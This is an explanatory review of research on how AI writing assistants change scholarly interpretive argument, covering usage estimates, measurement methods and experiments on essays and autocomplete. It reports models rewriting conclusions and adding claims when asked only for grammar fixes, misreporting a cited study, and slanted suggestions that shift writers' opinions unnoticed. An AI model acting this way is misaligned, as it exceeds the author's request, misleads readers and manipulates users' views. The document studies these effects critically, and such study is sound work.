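# How AI writing assistants affect interpretive argument in scholarship

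## What interpretive argument is and what authors hand over to an assistant

Interpretive argument is reasoning about what evidence means when it allows more than one reading. Historians do it when they explain why somebody wrote a letter, and sociologists when they explain what lay behind an interviewee's complaint. Laboratory scientists do it too, mostly in the discussion section of a paper, where they explain what their results mean. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many of these authors have given part of the work to a writing assistant, meaning a language model that suggests, drafts, revises or polishes text that a person will put their name to. Scholars disagree about whether this help affects only the prose or also the argument.

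Interpreting a source leaves an author much more room for choice than reporting a measurement does. If a chemist reports the wrong melting point, another chemist with the same substance and a decent thermometer can find the error. No instrument can settle whether a letter expresses fear or pride. A historian compares the letter with other letters, account books and what people in that place usually did, then picks the reading that seems to fit best, knowing that a competent colleague with the same papers might pick another. The historian is responsible for that choice. Readers can ask why this reading is better than its rival, and pointing to the evidence is not a full reply. The difference between the two tasks is one of degree, since measurements also need some interpreting and a new document can refute an interpretation.

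### What can change in a draft

An assistant can change four things in a passage of this kind: its wording, its framing (the choice of question, causal story and emphasis), the strength of its claim, and the selection of evidence. A small example, constructed for illustration, shows how they come apart. In 1851 an Irish tenant farmer writes to his son in Boston:

> Send no more money. We have no use for it here.

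The farmer may be proud, or comfortable, or angry with the son. A historian who has also read the landlord's rent book, and who writes English as a second language, drafts this:

> The father's refusal suggests that he feared a higher rent if the landlord's agent learned of the money. In 1850 the agent raised the rent of two neighbours who received money from America.

The historian asks an assistant to improve the passage. It might correct "suggest" to "suggests" and leave the rest alone, in which case only the wording has changed. Or it might return something like this:

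> The father's refusal suggests that he was too proud to live on his son's wages. Many parents of emigrants felt the same reluctance.

This reads well and gives the explanation that most readers would have guessed, but it is a different argument. The framing has changed from what the father feared to what sort of man he was. A generalisation about parents, with no document to support it, has replaced the rent book as evidence. The claim is exactly as tentative as before.

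Suppose instead that the assistant keeps the historian's explanation and the evidence about both neighbours, but writes that the refusal "shows" fear of a higher rent. The framing is the same, but the claim is now too strong, because two neighbours' rents make the reading plausible without establishing it.

The worry is that an assistant presents these changes as polish, so the author puts their name to a new argument without having weighed it against the old one. None of the changes is bad in itself. Pride may be the better reading, and a colleague who proposed it would be helping the historian.

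Authors can also use an assistant long before they have a draft. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) divides students' academic writing into five stages: ideation, sourcing, planning, drafting and reviewing. Older tools such as Grammarly mostly corrected grammar and vocabulary in finished text, whereas students can use a language model at every stage. Early use can make a change in the argument harder to detect. If the historian had begun by asking a model what the letter meant, the rent-book explanation might never have been written down, and there would be no earlier version to compare.

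### How many people use one

In a representative survey of American adults in January 2026, reported in Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, 44% had used AI at least once to revise something they had written, and 15% did so at least weekly. The figures are higher for researchers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose. Having tried a chatbot doesn't imply regular use, though. In *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025), only about a third of the responding sociologists reported using generative AI at least weekly, mainly for help with writing.

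Published papers can be used to check what people admit in surveys. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that had become markedly more common in biomedical abstracts by 2024, across nearly 1.2 million papers. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend forward and looked for use above that trend. For instance, the trend predicted that "these" would appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every LLM-assisted abstract contained the word, a quarter of all abstracts would have to be LLM-assisted to produce that increase. Pooling many marker words gives a tighter bound, and for whole papers the estimate reached 89% in December 2025.

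Using the same method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that assistance is about twice as common where authors say what their results mean as where they describe their procedure. Their estimates were 68% of passages from discussion sections, 67% of abstracts and 32% of passages from methods sections. They compared passages of equal length because longer sections are more likely to contain a marker word.

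These estimates assume that human vocabulary would have kept to its old trend. By now some authors may have picked up the words that models overuse, and others avoid them on purpose. A trace in the text also doesn't show what the model was used for. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share at 87% for the first half of 2026, but this includes authors who had a single section checked for grammar. Much of the use may be help of that kind. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share for 2025 at 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere.

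### Three suspected harms

The first suspicion is that assistants homogenise scholarship, making texts by different authors more alike than they would otherwise have been and, in particular, leading authors to settle on fewer readings of the same evidence. Suppose a hundred historians received the farmer's letter and the rent book. The claim would gain support if those with an assistant chose pride as the explanation far more often than those without, and lose support if the assisted group offered at least as many explanations as the other. Shared vocabulary alone would show little, because two historians can use the same stock phrases to defend opposite readings. Growing agreement in a field is weak evidence too, because fields also converge when somebody finds better evidence.

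A separate charge is that assistants make claims stronger or weaker without regard to the evidence. Overgeneralisation states a result more broadly than the study behind it supports. Ungrounded qualification adds a limit or doubt that nothing in the material supplied to the writer supports. Counting firmer and softer sentences can't settle the matter, because some drafts overstate their claims and others understate them, and a good editor corrects both. The charge gains support if revisions push well-supported and badly supported claims the same way, and loses support if the changes follow the evidence. For example, an assistant that followed the evidence would keep the historian's "suggests" when the evidence is two neighbours in the rent book, but change it to "shows" if the father's own diary turned up and gave the reason.

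The last claim, which is more about the author than the text, is that people who start from generated prose lose some of their own judgement: they consider fewer alternatives, overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or adopt the draft's view because they saw it before forming their own. Changing one's mind after reading a draft doesn't prove this, since a good draft should persuade. A better test would be to give some authors a generated draft with a flaw in it and check whether they notice the flaw and can later defend the reading against a rival. If they catch the flaw as often as authors who started from a blank page, and defend their conclusions as well, the claim fails for that task. It would also count against the claim if authors used the time they saved to go back to the archive.

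Either of these claims could be false while the other is true. For example, assistants could narrow the range of readings in a field and still get the strength of every author's claims right.

### How researchers measure the changes

The simplest tool is a word count. Hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", limit a writer's commitment to a claim, while boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", strengthen it. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific papers, counts ten hedges taken from the work of the applied linguist Ken Hyland (among them "might", "indicate", "appear" and "likely") and reports their frequency per 1,000 words. A count like this detects the change from "suggests" to "shows" in the historian's draft. It misses the change from fear to pride because both versions contain the same hedge.

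Comparisons of hedge counts should also account for differences between fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields, with the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences. A historian who hedges more than a mathematician therefore isn't necessarily more cautious. A hedge may also be mere habit. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes performed hesitancy from a genuine mark of uncertainty, and counting words from a list can't separate the two.

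Researchers often compare whole texts using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two lists is used to estimate how much a revision changed a text, or how widely a group of essays varies. But the numbers mix style with meaning. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this with sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the style, and a near-copy with one fact altered. In one set, the original described charged particles near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changed the metal to beryllium. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, a small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. The test was hard because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals,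 and larger models may do better. Extra training on this problem raised the share of cases in which the model placed the faithful rewrite closer, but only from 0.42% to 29.37%.

By the same logic, the "shows" version of the historian's passage would probably be very close to the draft in an embedding, while a faithful paraphrase in new words would be further away. When a study reports that essays moved closer together in an embedding, they may share an argument or only a style, and researchers need another measure to tell which. Separating content from style beforehand is hard. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) found a large amount of content left in embeddings designed to capture style, and treats the boundary between the two as a choice researchers have to make. In interpretive argument, the difference between "suggests" and "shows" is one of content, even if it looks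 stylistic.

Researchers can also use a language model as a judge. They give it thousands of texts with a fixed question, such as which stance an essay takes (for, against or neutral) or how strong a claim is, and then tally the answers. Such a judge could detect the swap from fear to pride that the hedge count misses, but surface features can affect its answers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to review differently worded versions of 504 papers. Adding hedges to confidently worded versions lowered the scores from all three models. Wording probably affects answers to a narrow question ("what reason does this passage give for the refusal?") less than it affects ratings of quality, and human readers can check a sample of the answers.

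AI-text detectors try to establish whether a model wrote a passage. Many measure how predictable the wording is, because models tend to choose likely words. So do many people writing in a second language, who often use a smaller vocabulary and plainer syntax. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors. One flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers. Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

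Some detectors wrongly flag non-native authors even on longer texts. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native authors, with a median length of 950 words across the whole collection. On the manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Professional human editing cut one detector's false alarms from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, an editing company. The study had no native-speaker group, so it can't settle the dispute with Turnitin about whether there is a gap between native and non-native writers. It also doesn't show how much generated text the detectors with the fewest false alarms would miss. If a study uses the wrong detector to sort papers into "assisted" and "unassisted", the assisted group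 will include authors who wrote every word themselves, and a difference between the groups may be partly a difference between first-language and second-language English.

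## An experiment on whether assistants change what an essay argues

In an experiment, researchers control who gets a model, so they don't have to guess which authors used one. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used experiments to test whether assistants change what an essay argues as well as how it sounds. In one study, people wrote an essay with or without access to a model. In another, models revised student essays from 2021, and the researchers compared the results with the students' own revisions. The paper also analyses peer reviews from a machine-learning conference. There is strong evidence that the models changed the prose but weaker evidence that they changed the conclusions, and a lot depends on what the author asked the model to do.

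### Does money lead to happiness?

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" without looking anything up online. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to a control group, who had to write unaided and would lose their $8 fee if they used AI. The other 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked through a chat window.

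In a pilot with eight people, about half ignored the model or asked it only for information and criticism. The researchers therefore sorted the 55 participants by how they had used the model before analysing any results. They classed participants as light users if they said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat log supported this. There were 28 light users, including 12 who had refused to let the model write any of the essay, and 27 heavy users.

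GPT-4o, a larger model, then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. Heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than the control group's. This is a relative increase, not the share of heavy users who changed their stance, though the paper's introduction confusingly calls it "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays". If the researchers compared simple proportions, the test statistic implies that roughly 43% of control essays and 73% of heavy users' essays were neutral.

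The paper gives two p-values for this comparison. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ.) One is 0.017, which fits the test statistic printed beside it. The other, in the main text, is "p < 0.036", which would imply shares nearer 38% and 64%. Both are below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn the result. But neither would be significant after a strict correction for three comparisons, and the study made more than three.

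The evidence on voice is much stronger. Heavy users rated their essays as far less in their own voice than the control group did (p < 0.001), and as somewhat less creative (p = 0.0385). An earlier version of the work, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reported both effects among 50 users, who may be among the later 100. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, which Abdulhai and colleagues call a "paradox of preferences" on the project's website. These results are compatible if people mainly wanted to submit a decent essay and be paid. More surprisingly, heavy users reported about as much struggle with the writing as people who had no help.

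Light users gave much the same ratings as the control group. Their essays were also scattered about as widely in a plot of text embeddings, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that consulting a model needn't distort an essay. That seems plausible, but 12 of the 28 light users were nearly equivalent to control group members, so some resemblance was guaranteed. Light use also affected the evidence people chose, as light users' essays cited expert opinion and the control group's rarely did.

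The model may have affected framing too. One light user submitted a draft and asked how to make the thinking clearer. The model proposed a new conclusion about whether financial stability is essential for happiness, instead of whether money leads to it. The writer made the same change in the finished essay. The writer may have done so anyway, because the draft already mentioned people too worried about paying for things to enjoy themselves. A count of generated words would miss a change like this, since a new question takes only one sentence.

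### Did the model make the essays neutral?

The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Somebody with no strong opinion about money and happiness might well hand over more of the writing, and would probably have written a neutral essay anyway. The fair comparison is therefore between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the shares estimated above imply that about 58% of the 55 were neutral, against 43% of the 45. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Including the light users dilutes any real effect of heavy use, so this doesn't show that the effect is absent, but the randomised part of the experiment provides much less support for it than the headline figure does.

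Two of the published chat logs show different ways a neutral essay can come about. One heavy user asked for ideas, then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The user's own request contained this balanced position, though the model's list of ideas may have prompted it. Another heavy user asked for an "objective" opening and a "subjective" continuation, then let the model determine what the essay would argue by telling it to reach a conclusion. The reply described the relationship between money and happiness as "multifaceted".

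Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the generated essays fail to convey what users think. The study can't establish that, because nobody asked the participants for their views on money before they started. The opening questionnaire covered their writing habits and attitudes to AI. Ratings of voice can't establish it either, since an essay can state its author's opinion without sounding like the author.

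It is also unclear what should count as neutral. One essay from the control group says that money can lead to happiness "for some people", and explains that it helps when it pays for food, safety or medical care. That answer is conditional, and arguably better than yes or no. A judge has to decide whether it takes a position, and GPT-4o might classify it differently from a human reader. GPT-4o might also treat the tidy prose of a smaller model from the same family differently from an amateur's. There are only 100 essays, so a couple of people who didn't know which group each essay came from could classify them by hand in a few days.

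The generated essays had another problem, which the stance labels don't measure. Heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and two of the published essays misreport a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, claiming it showed that life satisfaction stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Kahneman and Deaton found that people's evaluations of their lives kept rising with income, and that only their day-to-day emotional well-being levelled off. The participants had replaced arguments from their own experience, which they could judge, with evidence that they couldn't go online to check.

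### Revising essays on self-driving cars

Perhaps the heavy users didn't care enough about the task. An author who has already written a full draft and only wants it improved is in a different position, one closer to that of most scholars. To study this case, Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays and revisions from *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), by Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues. In 2021, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, as if for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each draft, on anything from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and the student then revised it.

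The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, sometimes with the expert's comments, and asked for five kinds of revision. The request they call "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which most editors would take as permission to change every sentence. The grammar request was "Revise this essay for grammar", with no instruction to leave the content alone. The other three asked the model to revise the essay, expand on its ideas, or finish it from the first paragraph.

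To see how far each revision moved an essay, the researchers computed embeddings of the drafts and revisions and reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They then plotted each revision as an arrow from the first draft to the revised essay. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer, ran roughly parallel and ended in a region where there were no human essays. The parallel arrows show that the models made the same sort of change regardless of what the essay said. They don't by themselves show that the essays became more alike, because essays that all move the same distance in the same direction stay as far apart as before.

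The size of the change depended heavily on the request. Without the expert's comments, the "minimal" rewrite request produced a shift of 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini, while the grammar request produced shifts of only 0.039 and 0.051. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift on a second embedding model's scale, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This isn't surprising, because the expert asked for changes in content in many of the comments, which was hard to reconcile with the grammar request. According to the paper's abstract, models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, but that claim refers to requests that included these comments.

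Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the words in each version, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(w) be the share of the draft made up by the word w, let Q(w) be its share of the revision, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Summing over all words,

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)].

The result is 0 if both versions use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If an editor replaces one word in a sentence of four different words, the result is 0.25.

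The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 for vocabulary replacement. When the researchers asked for a general revision and supplied the expert's comments, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. The rewrites labelled minimal averaged between 0.570 and 0.616 across the three models, so they replaced more vocabulary than Claude Haiku's general revisions. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. One student had written that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" in technology. When Gemini expanded the essay, it changed this to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries".

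Neither measure can establish that an argument has changed. Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores word order, so an edit from "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" to "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" scores 0. Because embeddings also reflect style, a switch from chatty first-person prose to something like a policy brief could account for much of the common direction.

A model's grammar edit should surely be judged against the student's draft. Abdulhai and colleagues use the students' revisions as the standard, because they think an assistant should produce what the author would have written with more time and effort. But students can change their minds when they revise. One essay opens with a car accident that injured some friends of the student's roommate, weighs both sides, and ends with the student wary of self-driving cars. In the revision, the student added a thesis that society shouldn't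 popularise them and a paragraph about lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit kept the balanced discussion and the wary ending, so in this case the student changed the argument more than the model did.

### A sceptical essay revised for grammar

By that standard, GPT-5 mini did badly on another essay. The student's draft argues that self-driving cars are dangerous, vulnerable to hackers and too expensive. The model rewrote most of the sentences, although the grammar needed little work. One sentence began with a lower-case letter, and "time and energy is" needed a plural verb.

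Some of the changes are defensible. The student had claimed that trials in several places were "proving" that the cars create more danger than their convenience is worth. In the edit, the trials "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. The student cited no results from these trials, so the weaker claim is better, though the change doesn't correct grammar. The edit also adds a passage on what hackers could do to a car, which the expert had probably asked for, since the student's own revision has one too. Other changes are mistakes. The student had listed Washington, D.C. alongside four states, and the edit calls all five of them states.

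The most important change is to the ending, where the student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and that the effort would be better spent on improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. After the grammar edit, the cars are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help", and only "in the near term". Society should improve ordinary cars "for now", "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies". The edit changes the student's rejection of the technology to a delay and adds a recommendation for more testing that is not in the draft. The student, who also had the expert's comments, left the closing paragraph unchanged.

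Claude Haiku made a stranger error when asked to correct grammar. A student had written that perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to welcome the cars. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready until the country can introduce them efficiently, but removed the "perhaps", so the claim is firmer even though the reason now counts against it.

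Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they support this with examples and don't count the cases among the 86 essays. They also describe a general drift towards supporting self-driving cars. The sceptical essay fits that description poorly, since all five of GPT-5 mini's versions remain sceptical. Several of them move towards caution and regulation, which is closer to the middle than to enthusiasm. Researchers could count the changed conclusions by showing readers the drafts and edits in random order and asking what each one concludes.

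By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined more than 880,000 texts and found that their core content survived when models polished and rewrote them, although the writing styles became more uniform. The two findings could both be right. The edited version of the sceptical essay keeps the student's topic, quotations and main objections, so a measure of overall content would probably rate it as faithful, even though it would mislead readers about whether the student would support further trials.

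### From student essays to scholarly prose

A historian who has spent two years on a set of letters has an opinion about them, knows the evidence behind it and will have to defend it to colleagues. That should make the historian less likely to adopt a generated argument wholesale than someone paid $8 to write an essay on happiness, so the 68.9% figure can't be applied to scholarship. The experiment also didn't cover authors writing in a second language, who have more to gain from help with their prose and may find it harder to notice a subtle change in meaning.

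The editing results are more relevant, because even a careful author could miss small failures of this kind. Someone checking a long article for awkward phrasing could easily overlook a "not" that has moved or an added "in the near term". In the case of the Irish farmer's letter, a drift towards neutrality would mean saying that the father's motives were complex. Sometimes that is the right reading, but if the historian has the rent book and has argued that the father feared a higher rent, it removes the claim that the article was written to make. Nobody in these studies was interpreting sources, so whether scholarly drafts drift in this way remains to be tested.

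The models were also small and cheap. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and authors in late 2026 can use much stronger systems. A stronger model may be better at leaving a claim alone when an author asks only for grammar corrections. Its changes may also be harder to spot, since it is less likely to write a sentence whose reason contradicts its conclusion. There is no good reason to expect other models to produce the same percentages that Abdulhai and colleagues report.

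The difference between requests is probably the most useful result for scholars. Referees' comments are the academic counterpart of the expert feedback in the editing study. An author who pastes in a draft and a referee's report, then asks for light corrections, creates much the same conflict that tripled the shift in the grammar edits. It would be safer to address the referee's points first, then ask for grammar corrections in a separate request that includes only the text. Even then, the author should compare the two versions sentence by sentence, starting with the conclusion.

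## Autocomplete suggestions that move the writer's own opinion

Checking a revision against the original draft protects an argument only if the author still believes the original. Several experiments suggest that an assistant can also change the author's mind. Researchers gave writers an autocomplete tool, which suggests a continuation when the writer pauses, and slanted its suggestions towards one side of a public question.

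In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first reported that autocomplete suggestions can move a writer's own opinion, using a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, a third saw suggestions that praised social media, and a third saw critical ones. Afterwards, 45% of the people who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Opinions shifted only slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable suggestions and 0.19 for the critical ones. The views expressed in the posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations.

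The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before the experiment, so they could compare groups but not measure how much each person's opinion had changed. They also couldn't tell whether writing with the assistant mattered, or whether reading the same arguments would have changed people's minds just as much.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all meant to favour testing, and could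 accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before assigning each of them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the model suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

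The survey scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". Dolan reports that in the first experiment, people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the unaided group. The average would shift by half a point if half the writers moved one step along the scale. The fixed list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the assisted writers moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's side, while the unaided writers didn't.

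Roughly three-quarters of people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their argument. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice the model's bias if they already agreed with it. Of those who probably agreed, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

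In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in opinion. With 1,097 people spread over several conditions and four topics, the experiment could have missed a small reduction, but it should have detected a large one. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. Warnings may work better there because a reader can discard a false claim, whereas a one-sided set of reasonable arguments contains nothing obvious to discard, and knowing that it is one-sided doesn't supply the missing arguments.

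### Why did their opinions move?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues favour the explanation that people come to believe the positions they have written in support of. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why this might happen. Writing something you don't believe may cause discomfort (cognitive dissonance), which you relieve by changing your mind. You may infer your opinion from what you wrote, as an observer would (self-perception). Or writing for one side may bring that side's arguments to mind more easily (biased scanning). The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these reasons.

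*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. The researchers reminded some of those arguing against their own view that they were free to refuse, and instructed the others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that opinions will change more among people who felt free, because the others can blame the instruction. Self-perception theory should predict the same, since an essay written to order reveals little about its author's opinions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their opinions changed. However, people who argued against their own view moved towards the position they had defended, compared with those who wrote the neutral essay. This supports the basic claim that arguing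 for a position can move the writer towards it, and gives some reason to prefer biased scanning as the explanation, since it fits the results best.

Another explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments that some people found convincing. The fixed list had a weaker effect, which is evidence that persuasion isn't the full explanation. But a reader can skim a list once and forget it, while autocomplete keeps placing an argument at the cursor, so some of its advantage may come from attention and repetition. The roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions also shifted their opinions, so the effect doesn't require inserting the model's words.

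Writers can still take up an idea after rejecting its wording. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined the topic. Across the 1,291 sessions, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that writers would cover it in text they wrote themselves 1.65 times as high.

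That figure probably overstates the influence. The model continued what people had already typed, so someone writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also suggests that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

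Another possible cause is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a number or opinion they met early. In the 2023 experiment, suggestions appeared about 1.5 seconds after a pause, often before the writer had decided what to say. If anchoring is the main cause, people's opinions should shift much less when they write down their own view first. If the main cause is writing in support of a view, their opinions should still shift whenever they elaborate the model's arguments. The survey weeks before the second experiment doesn't test this, because people may not have had their earlier answers in mind. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This precaution is easy to take, but its effect on opinions is untested.

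There is good evidence that slanted autocomplete shifts writers' opinions, at least for a short time, and fairly good evidence that it shifts them more than presenting the same arguments in a list does. The evidence about how it does this is much weaker.

### How readers judge the writer

An author can keep the same opinion and still approve a text that misleads readers about it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,501 British adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political propositions, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017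 readers rated both versions without being told that AI might be involved.

On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted versions made the same people seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. The odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high, an effect many authors writing in a second language would welcome. The writers could correct the paragraphs but edited only 23% of them, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

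A difference in tasks may explain why the shift here was towards extremity, while Abdulhai and colleagues found neutral essays among heavy users. Röttger's writers had to state a position before the model wrote anything, whereas Abdulhai's participants, who wrote about money and happiness, could ask for an essay without stating one. A model may well strengthen a position it is given and hedge when it is given none.

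The readers may have been right. Somebody with a firm opinion may write a timid paragraph, and the model's version could then reflect that opinion more faithfully. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. But Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped.

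The distortion was smaller when the writer gave the model more material. Across 20 scales, impressions changed by an average of 10.2 points when the model worked from a list of reasons and by 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. A scholar with a finished draft is closer to the full-paragraph case.

Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 writers, where pop-up notices that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance cut the added extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers got it down to 3.4 by generating several paragraphs and choosing the one that a trained model predicted would distort the stance least. Writers then preferred the AI version 48.8% of the time instead of 58.9%, probably because the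 chosen paragraphs also made them seem less clear and confident.

Few readers of an article based on archival sources can check the documents, so they rely partly on how sure the author seems. If an assistant makes every author seem sure, readers lose a useful signal.

### Would a historian's opinion move?

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers deliberately slanted the model's suggestions toward one side of an issue. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view. Journal editors and software companies have no obvious reason to slant suggestions this way for a historian of Irish emigration.

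But a slant can arise without anyone intending it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware, to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. One model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, made the posts it improved more supportive on every topic except atheism, where it made them less supportive. The others mostly showed similar patterns. The researchers scored opinions with text embeddings, so a more enthusiastic tone could account for some of the shift. Still, adding a conservative viewpoint to the instructions weakened or reversed the measured bias in favour of abortion, which suggests that the scores partly reflect opinion. The researchers didn't test whether the writers' own opinions changed.

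For the farmer's letter, the suggestions are more likely to favour the familiar explanation, pride. The historian types "The father refused the money because" and stops to think about the rent book, and the assistant offers a sensible suggestion about pride. A historian who already half expected pride is in the same position as the writers who agreed with the model and rarely noticed its slant. After ten such suggestions, the historian may find the fear of a higher rent less plausible, despite having seen no new evidence.

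This is speculation, and the effect may well be smaller for historians, who know their evidence and must defend their readings. Many scholars also paste text into a chat window instead of using autocomplete, so fewer suggestions interrupt them mid-thought. However, a complete generated draft could serve as a reference point in much the same way.

Expertise may protect people less than they think. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents denied it. The experiment tested house valuations rather than historical interpretation, and Requarth grants that scientific training might make people more resistant. Historians are probably better at resisting a suggestion when a document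 plainly contradicts it than when the evidence allows several readings.

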